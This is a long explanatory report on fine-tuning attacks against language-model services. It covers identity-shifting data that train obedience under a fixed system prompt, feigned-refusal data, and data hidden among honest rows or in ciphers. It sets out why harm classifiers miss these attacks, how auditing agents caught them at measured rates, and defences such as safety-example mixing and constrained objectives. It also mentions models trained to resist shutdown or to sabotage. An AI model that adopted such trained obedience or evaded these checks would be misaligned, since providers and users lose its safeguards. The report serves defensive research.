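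Classifiers of this kind were built to moderate content, not to screen fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* offers the company's classifier to developers for checking what its models generate, and gives the example of Inworld, a customer that uses it to keep virtual characters appropriate. Scoring the text makes sense for that purpose because the text itself might hurt somebody.

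### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

Lowering the filter's threshold can help when harmful examples score higher than ordinary ones but too low to be flagged. In the two patterns, the requests and answers are ordinary, so the examples may not score any higher. If the attacker's examples and an honest customer's examples have the same distribution of scores, every threshold flags the same share of each.

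A very low threshold can favour the attacker, because attack files can be short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider lowers τ until the classifier flags 1% of ordinary examples, and rejects any file with at least one flag. If the flags fall at random, a ten-example attack file passes about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), while an honest file of 1,000 examples passes about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Judging files by the share of flagged examples would be fairer to large files, but the expected share would be 1% for both files.

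### The 2023 figures

Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 openly harmful examples from their own attack: OpenAI's moderation API; Perspective, a Google service that scores online comments; and Detoxify, an open-source classifier of toxic language. They set the threshold at 0.7 for Perspective and Detoxify.

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
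| OpenAI moderation API | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

OpenAI's classifier caught between 21 and 38 of the 100 examples, depending on how far its two sets of flags overlapped. These results are for 2023 tools, on data in which the harm was obvious. The figures are probably low partly because a request for help with a crime can be polite, which matters most for tools designed to find abusive language.

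The researchers' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst score, so the text contained enough information to catch them. OpenAI's public classifier flagged some of them, but the screen OpenAI applied to fine-tuning files flagged none. Qi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had set the deployed screen to flag much less readily. They reported their results to the company before publication, and it may have changed the screen since.

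Neither these tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged the identity-shifting data. This isn't quite an independent test, because the researchers wrote those ten examples to get past OpenAI's classifier and their own judge. The result shows that identity-shifting data can pass these filters, but we can't use it to estimate how often a filter would miss such data written by somebody else.

The judge's failure to flag these examples is informative because it caught every openly harmful one. It compared each answer with a usage policy, and an explanation of gravity doesn't violate a usage policy. A more capable judge given the same task should also pass these examples.

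A provider could give the judge a different task, such as looking for system prompts that put obedience above everything else. This might catch identity-shifting data even one example at a time, since every example contains the role instruction. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence against scoring examples for harm than against reading them individually. But the judge would also have to distinguish these prompts from legitimate role prompts, and it would find nothing in an ordinary dataset like Alpaca.

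### A newer classifier in 2025

Egler and colleagues repeated the check in 2025, running a newer OpenAI moderation model on all eight of their attack datasets. These included the two patterns, programming answers with security flaws, and harmful text hidden in ciphers. The model flagged no examples in most of the datasets.

Most of the flags were on two datasets, the feigned-refusal data and a mixed dataset. Both were adapted from HelpSteer, an ordinary Nvidia dataset, and the classifier flags 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. One flagged text discusses what death is and why people fear it. A classifier trained to find violence and self-harm might flag such a text, but training on it would clearly not harm a model.

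The mixed dataset is the more informative of the two because it contains both honest and adversarial examples. Egler and colleagues mixed the ten identity-shifting examples with 990 from HelpSteer, and the classifier flagged none of the ten. It flagged other examples for their subject matter, not their intent. At HelpSteer's overall rate, it would flag about 106 of the 990 ordinary examples, so a provider that deleted every flagged example would lose about a tenth of the honest data without removing any of the attack.

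The flags on the feigned-refusal data are no better as a warning, because an honest customer who uploaded the same part of HelpSteer would probably get about as many. The refusal followed by an answer makes these data dangerous, and a harm classifier is unlikely to flag a paragraph about safety policy.

Egler and colleagues trained all eight attack models through OpenAI's service, on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the company's deployed checks, whatever they add to the public classifier, didn't stop these attacks either. They also trained a model there on plain HelpSteer, despite its many flags.

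Egler and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Davies and others for the general argument that some datasets cannot be caught by checking examples one at a time, because every example in them is harmless on its own.

### False alarms on honest data

If filters flag data by its subject matter, they should most often flag honest customers who work with unpleasant or contentious text. *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, offers some anecdotal support. One customer tried to train on a public 2018 benchmark for detecting the stance of Twitter posts, and OpenAI blocked the file. The posts are mostly short political statements, some with offensive language, and the customer guessed that the filter was overreacting to either the politics or the language.

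Another customer in the thread wanted to train a model on moderation examples. Such a dataset has to contain the material the model is supposed to recognise, so the examples that make the dataset useful will get high harm scores. The customer removed whatever the public classifier flagged, but OpenAI still blocked the file.

Complaints like these can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because customers whose files pass have no reason to post. They do show that a customer whose file is rejected may have no idea which of a thousand examples to change. The rejection notices quoted on the forum don't identify the examples or the kind of harm, while Microsoft's notice lists the kinds of harm but not the examples. Vague notices do benefit the provider, because attackers can learn less from them.

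### What providers state about screening

In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it screens training data for conflicts with its safety standards, to preserve the default model's safety features. Checking the text protects the trained model reasonably well against openly harmful data, but identity-shifting data can pass the check and still undermine those features. By June 2026, OpenAI's customer guide described only tests of the finished model.

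Microsoft's July 2025 guide is more explicit about the data, but it describes a narrow screen with four categories of harm. Malware and fraud, two of the uses that Qi and colleagues tested, don't obviously fit any of them, and obedience to the user certainly doesn't. The guide doesn't mention checking, before training, what the examples would teach a model as a set.

### The privacy cost

The loss of privacy that Qi and colleagues object to mostly affects customers who have done nothing wrong. The conflict is hard to avoid because good training data are often sensitive. OpenAI advises customers to make their examples as realistic as possible and suggests historical, logged and expert data as sources. A clinic's or bank's logged data might be real people's messages, and a company may have paid for expert answers that it doesn't want a competitor to have.

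The provider must hold the file to train on it, so screening adds no new access, only another use of the data and perhaps another copy. Microsoft limits both by running its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's service, and by not storing training data for the evaluations. In its data terms, last updated in October 2025, Microsoft also promises that training data are not available to other customers or to OpenAI, and that it won't use them to train general-purpose models without permission.

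Under those terms, human review covers prompts and answers from models in use, and a team manager has to approve each reviewer's access. The terms describe no such procedure for training files.

Per-example moderation fits these promises well because a program can score a text and keep only the verdict, without any employee reading the text. A check that compares examples with one another has to handle much more of the customer's data at once, and a person who investigates its warnings may have to read some of it. Providers could reduce that intrusion by having a model do the first reading inside the customer's own workspace, but they would still have to decide what evidence to keep in case the customer disputes the result.

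## Why does fixed wording give the data away, and how often do audits catch it?

In both patterns, the training examples usually start with the same words because they share the system prompt that later triggers the new behaviour. This repetition makes the attack work. Moderation that checks one example at a time can't detect the repetition, even across a thousand examples, but anyone who compares the examples can easily find the prompt.

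### What remains after removing duplicates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file has 5,000 rows, each beginning with the same 60-word preamble. The preambles add up to 300,000 words, or 20 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If a program removes the duplicates, only one preamble remains, which a person can read in about 15 seconds.

The program doesn't need to understand the text. If *n*(*s*) is the number of rows with system prompt *s*, and *m* is the number of rows in the file *D*, the share of the file that has the most common prompt is

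$$c(D) = \frac{\max_s \, n(s)}{m}$$

In the example, *c* is 1. The same count works on parts of the answers. It would reveal the set phrase of agreement in identity-shifting data, and the fixed sentence between the safety talk and the real answer in feigned-refusal data.

But a shop training a customer-service assistant might also have 5,000 rows with the same preamble, which gives the assistant's name, its tone and the returns policy, so *c* is 1 there too. A provider that rejected files for repetition would turn away many of the customers fine-tuning is meant for. The count shows which text is worth reading, but somebody still has to judge what it means.

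Two of the files that Egler and colleagues used are unusually good for comparison. HelpSteer, an ordinary Nvidia dataset, has a system prompt that consistently instructs the model to respond as helpfully as possible. The feigned-refusal attack file, which the researchers adapted from HelpSteer, includes the same instruction in every row. The two files are about equally repetitive, and many of their requests are of the same kind. The attack file differs in also instructing the model to discuss safety policy before it answers.

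One way to judge a repeated instruction is to ask how it would affect the model's response to a harmful request. An instruction to obey without exception would matter if someone asked for malware, but a returns policy wouldn't. Some legitimate instructions look more like malicious ones. A game studio may tell its character never to step out of the role, and a bank may want a caution before every answer about investments. The bank's data look a little like feigned refusals because a warning comes before the help, but the warning concerns the customer's question and the model doesn't decline anything. In feigned-refusal data, the safety talk comes before answers to requests that raise no safety issue, so a reviewer has to compare the instruction with the requests to spot the problem.

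A capable reader may be able to spot an attack from a single sample. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), language models that checked individual samples for hidden malicious intent reliably flagged both patterns, though OpenAI's moderation API flagged neither. Davies, Winsor and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, likewise say that samples from earlier fine-tuning attacks "can be easily flagged as suspicious". Both findings concern attacks. A provider also needs to know how often the same reader would flag an honest role prompt, which is much harder to find out.

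### The prompt shows the auditor what to test

The attacker's prompt is in the training file, so an auditor can copy it and place it before each harmful test request. Standard safety tests don't include this prompt.

Four measurements then separate the possible causes. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, *s*\* the prompt from the training file and *s*₀ an ordinary one. The damage that depends on the prompt is

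$$[\,r(\text{tuned}, s^*) - r(\text{base}, s^*)\,] - [\,r(\text{tuned}, s_0) - r(\text{base}, s_0)\,]$$

Here "base" means the provider's model before the customer's training. In the audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo after identity-shifting training, the four rates were 84%, 0%, 10% and 0%, so 74 percentage points of damage appeared only with the prompt from the file. A standard test could have found only the 10% that appeared with an ordinary prompt.

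These measurements can also clear an honest customer. Suppose the shop's preamble includes a clumsy sentence about always doing what its customers want. If the tuned model still refuses harmful requests with that preamble in place, the provider has a much better reason to release it than if it had only guessed what the sentence was for.

### Eight attacks and five ordinary datasets

Egler and colleagues tested how well an AI agent can do this work without being told what to look for. Their agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, with no extra training. They didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers or questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

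The agent audited 13 fine-tuned models, eight from attacks and five from ordinary data. Two of the attack models were trained on identity-shifting and feigned-refusal data, and a third on the mixed dataset, in which 1% of the rows were identity-shifting examples. Two more had learned to read and write harmful text in ciphers. One had learned to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave far beyond programming, and another had learned to write it only after a trigger string. The last was trained on plain number sequences from a misaligned model. Such sequences can pass on that model's traits even though the numbers don't refer to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

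The ordinary datasets were Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein sequences labelled with linked diseases, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers chose some of these to be difficult for auditors. For example, an auditor might mistake the insecure code for a malicious dataset, but the teaching version doesn't cause the wider misbehaviour.

The agent could read the training file one row at a time or ask for a summary of the whole file. It could send the same prompt to the tuned model and the original and compare their answers. It could also run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 tests, either unchanged or with a system prompt and other changes taken from the training data. It could write and run Python code, mostly to encode and decode ciphers. The agent chose which tools to use and when to stop.

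The agent had instructions to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether the bad behaviour spreads beyond one subject. The instructions did not mention any particular attack. The agent then gave a risk score, where 0 to 2 meant minimal risk and 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

Egler and colleagues published extracts from audits of both patterns. In one, the agent read the ten identity-shifting examples and concluded that they train the model to adopt an obedient persona that ignores safety guidelines whenever the system prompt appears. In the other, it found the same instruction in all 1,000 feigned-refusal rows. It called this a jailbreak in which the model first acknowledges safety concerns to seem compliant, then answers the harmful request anyway. In both cases, the agent then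 queried the models with the training prompt and got the harmful answers it had predicted. Both audits ended with a score of 9.

The agent worked out from the text alone how each attack functions, including the purpose of the refusal. Content filters don't do this, and a human reviewer can check the agent's explanation.

### How often the agent caught an attack

The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set had 160 audits of attack models and 100 of ordinary models. The table shows the detection rate at thresholds that allow false positive rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

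| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
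| Data, questions, tailored test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined (data and questions) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Reading the data was the most useful single tool. Agents that only asked questions detected almost nothing, because an agent that hasn't read the file doesn't know which prompt to use. With the file, the tailored test raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 20.3% to 47.7%, and the full set of tools raised it to 56.2%.

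These rates are imprecise because, with only 100 audits of ordinary models, a 1% false positive rate means one wrongly flagged audit. When the researchers removed Python from the auditor's full set of tools, detection at that rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at a 5% false positive rate it hardly changed. A few ordinary models probably happened to score a point higher, which raised the threshold above most attacks' scores. Losing Python can't plausibly explain most of the drop. The area under the ROC curve takes every threshold into account and gives the chance that a random attack audit scores higher than a random ordinary one. It was 0.849 with the training data alone and 0.811 with the full set of tools, so the study doesn't show that more tools improve detection.

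Combining audits looks more promising. Ten agents audited the same job with only the data and questions. An eleventh read their conclusions, could check their transcripts, and investigated further before giving the final score. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. A single agent can give too much weight to one odd row or one bad answer, and the other agents' conclusions give the final auditor a reason to doubt that agent's judgment.

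Detection also depended on the model running the agent. With data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, correctly gave ordinary jobs low scores, but it couldn't get the attack models to misbehave and so found little evidence against them.

All of these percentages pool eight attacks, so the rate for either pattern could be far from the average. At a threshold of 9, which gave the 56.2%, Egler and colleagues detected every attack at least some of the time. They least often detected subliminal learning, whose data are strings of numbers with little to interpret. Both patterns have an instruction that spells out the behaviour, so an auditor would probably do better on them, but we can't confirm this from the pooled figure.

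### Ten rows in a thousand

The dataset with 1% adversarial rows tests whether an attacker can hide an instruction by surrounding it with honest data. An agent that reads individual rows will probably miss the instruction. If it read 20 random rows out of 1,000, it would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten adversarial rows.

A larger sample is more likely to include hidden rows, but it can still miss them. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row dataset and reports any consistent pattern that could make a model behave badly. It is also instructed to say when a dataset is clean and not to invent problems. A random sample of that size would include at least one of ten hidden rows about 65% to 89% of the time.

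Egler and colleagues had a cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the whole file in blocks of 100 rows instead of sampling it. The model copied suspicious rows word for word, and another instance condensed the results for the auditor, who needs the attacker's exact wording to test the trained model. The researchers credit this tool with finding an attack that their agent otherwise missed.

In the published audit, the summaries highlighted the role instruction, and the agent tested it on GPT-4.1. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 51.00% of the test requests with the instruction and 2.33% with an ordinary prompt, so a provider that ran only the standard test would have seen nothing unusual. The untrained model did so for 5.33% of requests with the instruction, the same rate it had in the separate audit of the Alpaca model.

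A simple count of the rows by system prompt would also have worked here. The ten adversarial rows would form their own group, so a reviewer would have only one more instruction to read.

### One real attack for every eighteen false alarms

Attacks are probably rare among fine-tuning jobs. Suppose that 10 jobs in 10,000 are malicious. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the auditor would catch about 6 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 honest jobs, or about 100. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

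$$\frac{10 \times 0.562}{10 \times 0.562 + 9{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 5\%$$

A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped, and four attackers would still get through. So a flag is better used to start a closer review than to block the job. The audit reports make this easier because they include the suspicious instruction and the test results, so a reviewer who disagrees can see why the agent flagged the job.

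The obvious remedy is to audit flagged jobs again, but two audits don't make independent errors, because some honest datasets look worrying every time. If the errors were independent, only about 1 honest job in the 10,000 and about 3 of the 10 attacks would be flagged by both audits. The combined audits probably did well partly because the final agent could weigh the earlier evidence instead of counting votes.

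Money is a smaller obstacle. An audit with data and questions took several minutes and about 24 turns. It cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Auditing all 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000, against $1.2 million in training fees. At the 20.3% detection rate for those tools, the provider would catch two attackers at about $5,000 each, before paying anyone to review the false alarms. The full set of tools costs more, and ten combined audits would cost at least $10 a job. These sums are still modest for a provider, although they would be a larger share of the training fee for customers with small files and cheap training runs.

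### Five honest datasets are a thin sample

The study's false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five datasets. Auditing Alpaca 20 times shows how consistently an agent scores Alpaca, but gives little evidence of how it would score data from a law firm or a game studio.

If an auditor always wrongly flagged the same tenth of honest customers' datasets, five datasets chosen at random would include none of them 59% of the time. It would take about 300 honest datasets without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. Egler and colleagues didn't choose their datasets at random, and the difficult ones may have made the auditor look worse than it would on everyday business data. The sample is too small to tell whether the result overstates or understates the false alarm rate.

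Other audits have the same weakness. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent to look for models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly. The pair caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. The detection result is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to show how often an audit would wrongly flag an honest one.

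More importantly for role prompts, none of the five ordinary datasets appears to be built around a persona. The closest are HelpSteer, with its standing request to be helpful, and the teaching code, where each of 6,000 requests includes a justification and a note that the vulnerabilities are intentional. In the published audits, HelpSteer scored 3 and the teaching code 6. The agent counted the justifications against the customer, describing them as a way around the model's safeguards, although they explain what the code is for and this version of the insecure-code data doesn't make a model broadly misaligned.

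The agent made a different kind of mistake with the protein data. It noticed that the tuned model gave short, definite disease links where the original model had given long answers and admitted uncertainty, and it treated this as a risk of medical misinformation. But the customer presumably wanted this change, since the dataset pairs each sequence with a disease.

But the agent also found that, with the training prompt, the protein model answered questions about weapons and toxicity that the original model had refused. Although the prompt was honest and described an ordinary scientific job, it got past some of the model's refusals, much as an attacker's prompt would. The agent gave this job a 6 as well.

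A score of 6 therefore covers quite different cases. The published audit of the subliminal-learning model also ended in a 6, although that model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original (4.33% versus 5.33%). The agent found nothing that clearly distinguished a deliberate attack from teaching material or a protein classifier. Part of the difficulty is that the score measures danger, not the customer's intent.

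An auditor that tries enough tricks will also find some evidence of lost safety in many benign models. In an audit of the Alpaca model, the agent encoded a request for ways to destroy property in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the tuned model listed methods such as vandalism and arson. This loss of safety was real but mild.

Two studies from 2026 suggest ways to reduce such false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the original and tuned models' predictions to find tasks on which they differ, then looks for words that recur unusually often in the tuned model's output. The check consistently flagged two clean models, one in a set of 30 and one in a set of 48. In both cases the suspicious words came from a task the model had been honestly trained on, which the method couldn't rule out without a list of such tasks. A provider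 that has the training file can look up those tasks.

*CANARY* (2026) checks a model's internal state for signs of harmful training. Fine-tuning on a benign legal persona produced no signal, with results no better than chance at every dose tested, so the check didn't flag a new role as dangerous. But the harmful data in that comparison were bad medical advice. Leong and colleagues found that an identity-shifted model still represents harmful requests as harmful internally, so a check that detects training on bad advice may not detect training for obedience.

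### Did the agent recognise the attacks?

Qi and colleagues published the identity-shifting data in 2023, and other researchers have discussed it often since. Claude Sonnet 4's training data may well have included descriptions of the attack, or even its exact wording. If so, the model could have recognised the text instead of working out its purpose, and it would do worse against an attacker who wrote something new.

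Egler and colleagues raise this possibility for a different attack. The data with a trigger string received some of the highest average scores, and they suggest that the agent had probably trained on documents about "sleeper agents", a common name for models that misbehave only when triggered. The results for subliminal learning also fit. The agent caught that attack least often, and the research on it came out in July 2025, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4. But the subliminal learning data also contain the least to read, which could explain the difference without recognition.

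Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the agent recognizing the attack. The measured gap between 84% and 0% for the obedient role would be the same if the agent had never heard of the attack. The agent also learned two ciphers from examples well enough to ask harmful questions in them and read the answers, which it couldn't have done just by remembering that such attacks exist. Recognition could still have affected how quickly it became suspicious and which test it chose to run, so the detection rate is probably best taken as a rate for published attacks.

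Attackers could also try to distract or mislead the auditing agent, since it reads text they wrote. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed. A plain count of repeated prompts is useful here because it doesn't interpret the text, so this kind of manipulation doesn't affect it.

### Data with no instruction to read

Fixed wording helps a reader only if it describes the behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets whose wording does not describe the behaviour they train. These datasets look like ordinary training data but change a model in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down.

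They then tested whether readers could predict the change, using 64 of the datasets, chosen to range from fairly obvious to very surprising. Machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. The datasets came from a search that rewarded hard-to-predict effects, so the figures provide little evidence about everyday customer data. But they show that a careful human reader is a weak safeguard against a side effect the text never mentions, and that an AI reader can be considerably better.

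The two patterns are much easier to spot than surprising datasets because the behaviour appears in the text, so the human result for those datasets shouldn't be used to predict how well people would spot either pattern.

When a dataset has no revealing instruction, researchers can try to reconstruct one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the answers in the file. A language model then uses that prompt to predict five ways training might change the original model's behaviour. This gives the auditor a readable summary of what the answers have in common. In identity-shifting data, the attacker has already put such a prompt in the file.

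*GradShield* (2026) avoids interpretation by scoring each example for the harm it would do in fine-tuning. Identity-shifting data generally scored higher than two ordinary datasets, Alpaca and a collection of dialogue summaries. The scores may still overlap, so a threshold could also produce false alarms. OpenAI's moderation scores did not separate the identity-shifting data from the ordinary datasets at all.

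An auditor can also prompt the trained model to describe what it learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons that train a model to report what fine-tuning has taught it. The researchers tried them on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in ciphers, a behaviour the adapters had not been trained on. Between 7% and 28% of the raw answers described the hidden behaviour, depending on the model. A single answer is therefore unreliable, but a provider can collect many. The researchers use another program to rank the recurring claims and keep the five most likely. An auditor could then test those claims on the model, as it would test an instruction found in the file.

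## What protects the model if such data get through?

Audits before deployment miss some attacks, so a provider also needs protection that works on data nobody has flagged. Most published defences change the training, which the provider runs. Because the provider doesn't know which files are malicious, it has to apply the defence to every customer, so the drawbacks for honest customers matter as much as the protection.

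### Mixing in safety examples

The ordinary training objective has no term for keeping the model's refusals, and the simplest defence adds one. The provider mixes its own examples into the customer's file, each pairing a harmful request *h* with a refusal *r*, and trains the model on everything together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(r_j \mid s_j, h_j)$$

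The first sum covers the customer's *m* examples and the second the provider's *n* safety examples.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples from a public set into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's harmfulness rate was 87.3% after training on the ten identity-shifting examples alone. It fell to 43.3% with three safety examples, 40.0% with five and 13.0% with ten. The original model's rate was 0%, so some damage remained even when refusals made up half of the training data. The researchers expected this because the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and imitating a few written refusals may not restore the same safety.

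The proportion of refusals seems to matter. With 100 openly harmful examples, 10 safety examples lowered the rate only from 91.8% to 72.1%, while 100 lowered it to 23.0%. With Alpaca, the ordinary instruction dataset, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 did no better.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure how much adding refusals harms useful fine-tuning, and said that measuring this would require tests on many different tasks. Adding one refusal for every customer example would roughly double the training data. A model trained on so many refusals might also start declining ordinary requests.

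Another of their experiments suggests a weakness. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples, with a trigger phrase in every harmful request. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it, so a model can learn to refuse in one setting and comply in another. In identity-shifting data, the role instruction creates the setting. A provider would therefore be wise to include the customer's own system prompt in its safety examples, so that the model learns to refuse under the prompt that might otherwise lead it to comply.

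### Limiting changes to the opening

If safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, a provider can try to protect those tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that limits how far each token's probability can move:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\big(1+\rho_t^{-\beta_t}\big)\Big]$$

Here ρₜ is the probability of the token at position *t* in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the original model. The number βₜ sets how strict the limit is at that position, and the average is over the customer's examples.

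The effect is easier to see in the size of the training steps. The new objective multiplies the ordinary step for each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so ρ and the multiplier are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has since made a token 100 times more likely. For the second to fifth tokens, the researchers set β to 2, which makes the multiplier about 0.0002, so the token's probability practically stops rising. For every token after the fifth, they set β to 0.1, and the multiplier is still 0.77. For the first token, they set β to 0.5.

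After training on identity-shifting data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.5% of requests with the ordinary objective and 8.1% with the constrained one. For Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 83.6% and 9.1%. With the constrained objective, the rates after training on openly harmful data were lower, at 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma, so some of the effect of identity-shifting data seems to persist despite the limit on changes to the opening of an answer. The constrained objective doesn't depend on detecting suspicious data, because it applies the same limits to every file.

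A feigned refusal limits what protecting the opening can achieve, because the harmful part of the answer comes after it.

The constraint's effect on useful fine-tuning depended on the model and the task. The researchers fine-tuned both models to summarise conversations, write database queries and solve maths problems. With the constraint, Gemma's scores stayed within 0.6 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama-2 scored 1.6 points lower on summaries and 0.6 lower on queries. Llama-2's maths accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 37.4% with the constraint, about a quarter less improvement.

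Llama-2 could still learn a rigid new format under the constraint. Its score on the database task rose from 14.9 before training to 98.5 after constrained training. This is reassuring for customers who want answers to begin in an unusual way, since the constraint might be expected to hurt them most.

### A secret prompt for refusals

Both malicious patterns tie a behaviour to a fixed prompt. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle as a defence. The provider adds safety examples to the customer's file, as in ordinary mixing, but starts each one with a secret prompt, placed before the system prompt, that the customer's examples don't contain. The model learns to connect the secret prompt with refusing harmful requests, and the provider then adds the prompt to every conversation with the finished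 model.

The secret prompt is a string of 150 random tokens. Customers can't easily guess it, and it has no meaning that could interfere with their instructions. Random tokens also worked somewhat better than readable safety prompts. In a test with openly harmful data, the attack succeeded on 3.64% of requests with the random string, compared with 7.27% and 7.64% with two readable prompts.

For the identity-shifting test, the researchers built 100 examples from Alpaca requests. The attack's success rate fell from 89.45% to 0.36% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 48.72% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both results are slightly below the original models' rates of 3.27% and 5.45%.

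These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a feigned refusal would count as safe even if the rest of the answer was harmful. In their main tests, they also chose one safety example from each of the 11 categories of harm in the test set. Choosing the examples at random instead raised the success rate after openly harmful training from 3.64% to 7.64%, and having a language model write them raised it to 20.73%. A provider might therefore get less protection against kinds of harm that its safety examples don't cover.

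Two further tests on Llama-2, again with openly harmful data, show that the training creates the effect. Adding the secret prompt to a model trained on ordinary safety examples lowered the attack success rate only from 34.91% to 33.09%. Leaving the prompt out of conversations with a model trained to respond to it raised the rate from 3.64% to 26.18%. The defence therefore works only while the provider controls every conversation, and a customer who discovered the prompt could try to undo the link between the prompt and safe behaviour.

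The defence makes the model slightly worse at honest customers' tasks. When Wang and colleagues added 55 safety examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2 scored 0.45 instead of 0.48 for summarising conversations and 0.92 instead of 0.95 for database queries. Models trained on identity-shifting data also did slightly worse with the defence on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 65.24% with the defence and 68.23% without it. The attack itself did more harm, lowering accuracy from 82.49% to 68.23%. The provider also has to process 150 extra tokens in every conversation.

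### Stronger limits for riskier data

A fixed constraint restricts honest and malicious customers equally. Goel and colleagues try to avoid this with adaptive regularisation, which holds the model closer to its original behaviour when the training data look dangerous. For each batch of examples, a safety critic produces a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and the training minimises

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{data}} + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

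The first term is the ordinary penalty for failing to reproduce the customer's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which penalizes moving away from it. The first term gets 90% of the weight when the critic rates the risk as zero, and the second gets 90% when the rating is at its highest.

The researchers built two critics. One is a probe that uses the original model's internal state, before that model writes an answer, to predict whether the request will lead to a harmful answer. The other is a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, which scores answers from both the original model and the model in training for harm.

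Goel and colleagues tested the method on five open models newer than those in the other identity-shifting tests. They wrote 100 identity-shifting examples and compared their method with the constrained objective. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that led to harmful answers.

| Model | Before training | No defence | Constrained objective | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
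| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.44% | 18.00% | 12.00% | 8.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 19.67% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 4.33% | 1.00% | 3.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44% | 22.83% | 20.17% | 16.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.33% | 20.67% | 16.50% | 15.84% |

The attack did far less damage here than in the earlier tests, and far less than openly harmful data did to the same five models. The newer models may resist this pattern better, but the attack may also have been weaker, because the researchers wrote their own version of the data and trained the models differently.

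Both defences worked well on Llama-3.1-8B and poorly on the two Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive regularisation prevented only about a third of the damage and the constrained objective about a seventh. So the constrained objective's good results on Llama-2 and Gemma don't carry over to every model. Some differences between the two defences are too small to rely on. On Phi-3.5-mini, they differ by 4 points, while the reported spread for each is 4.33 points.

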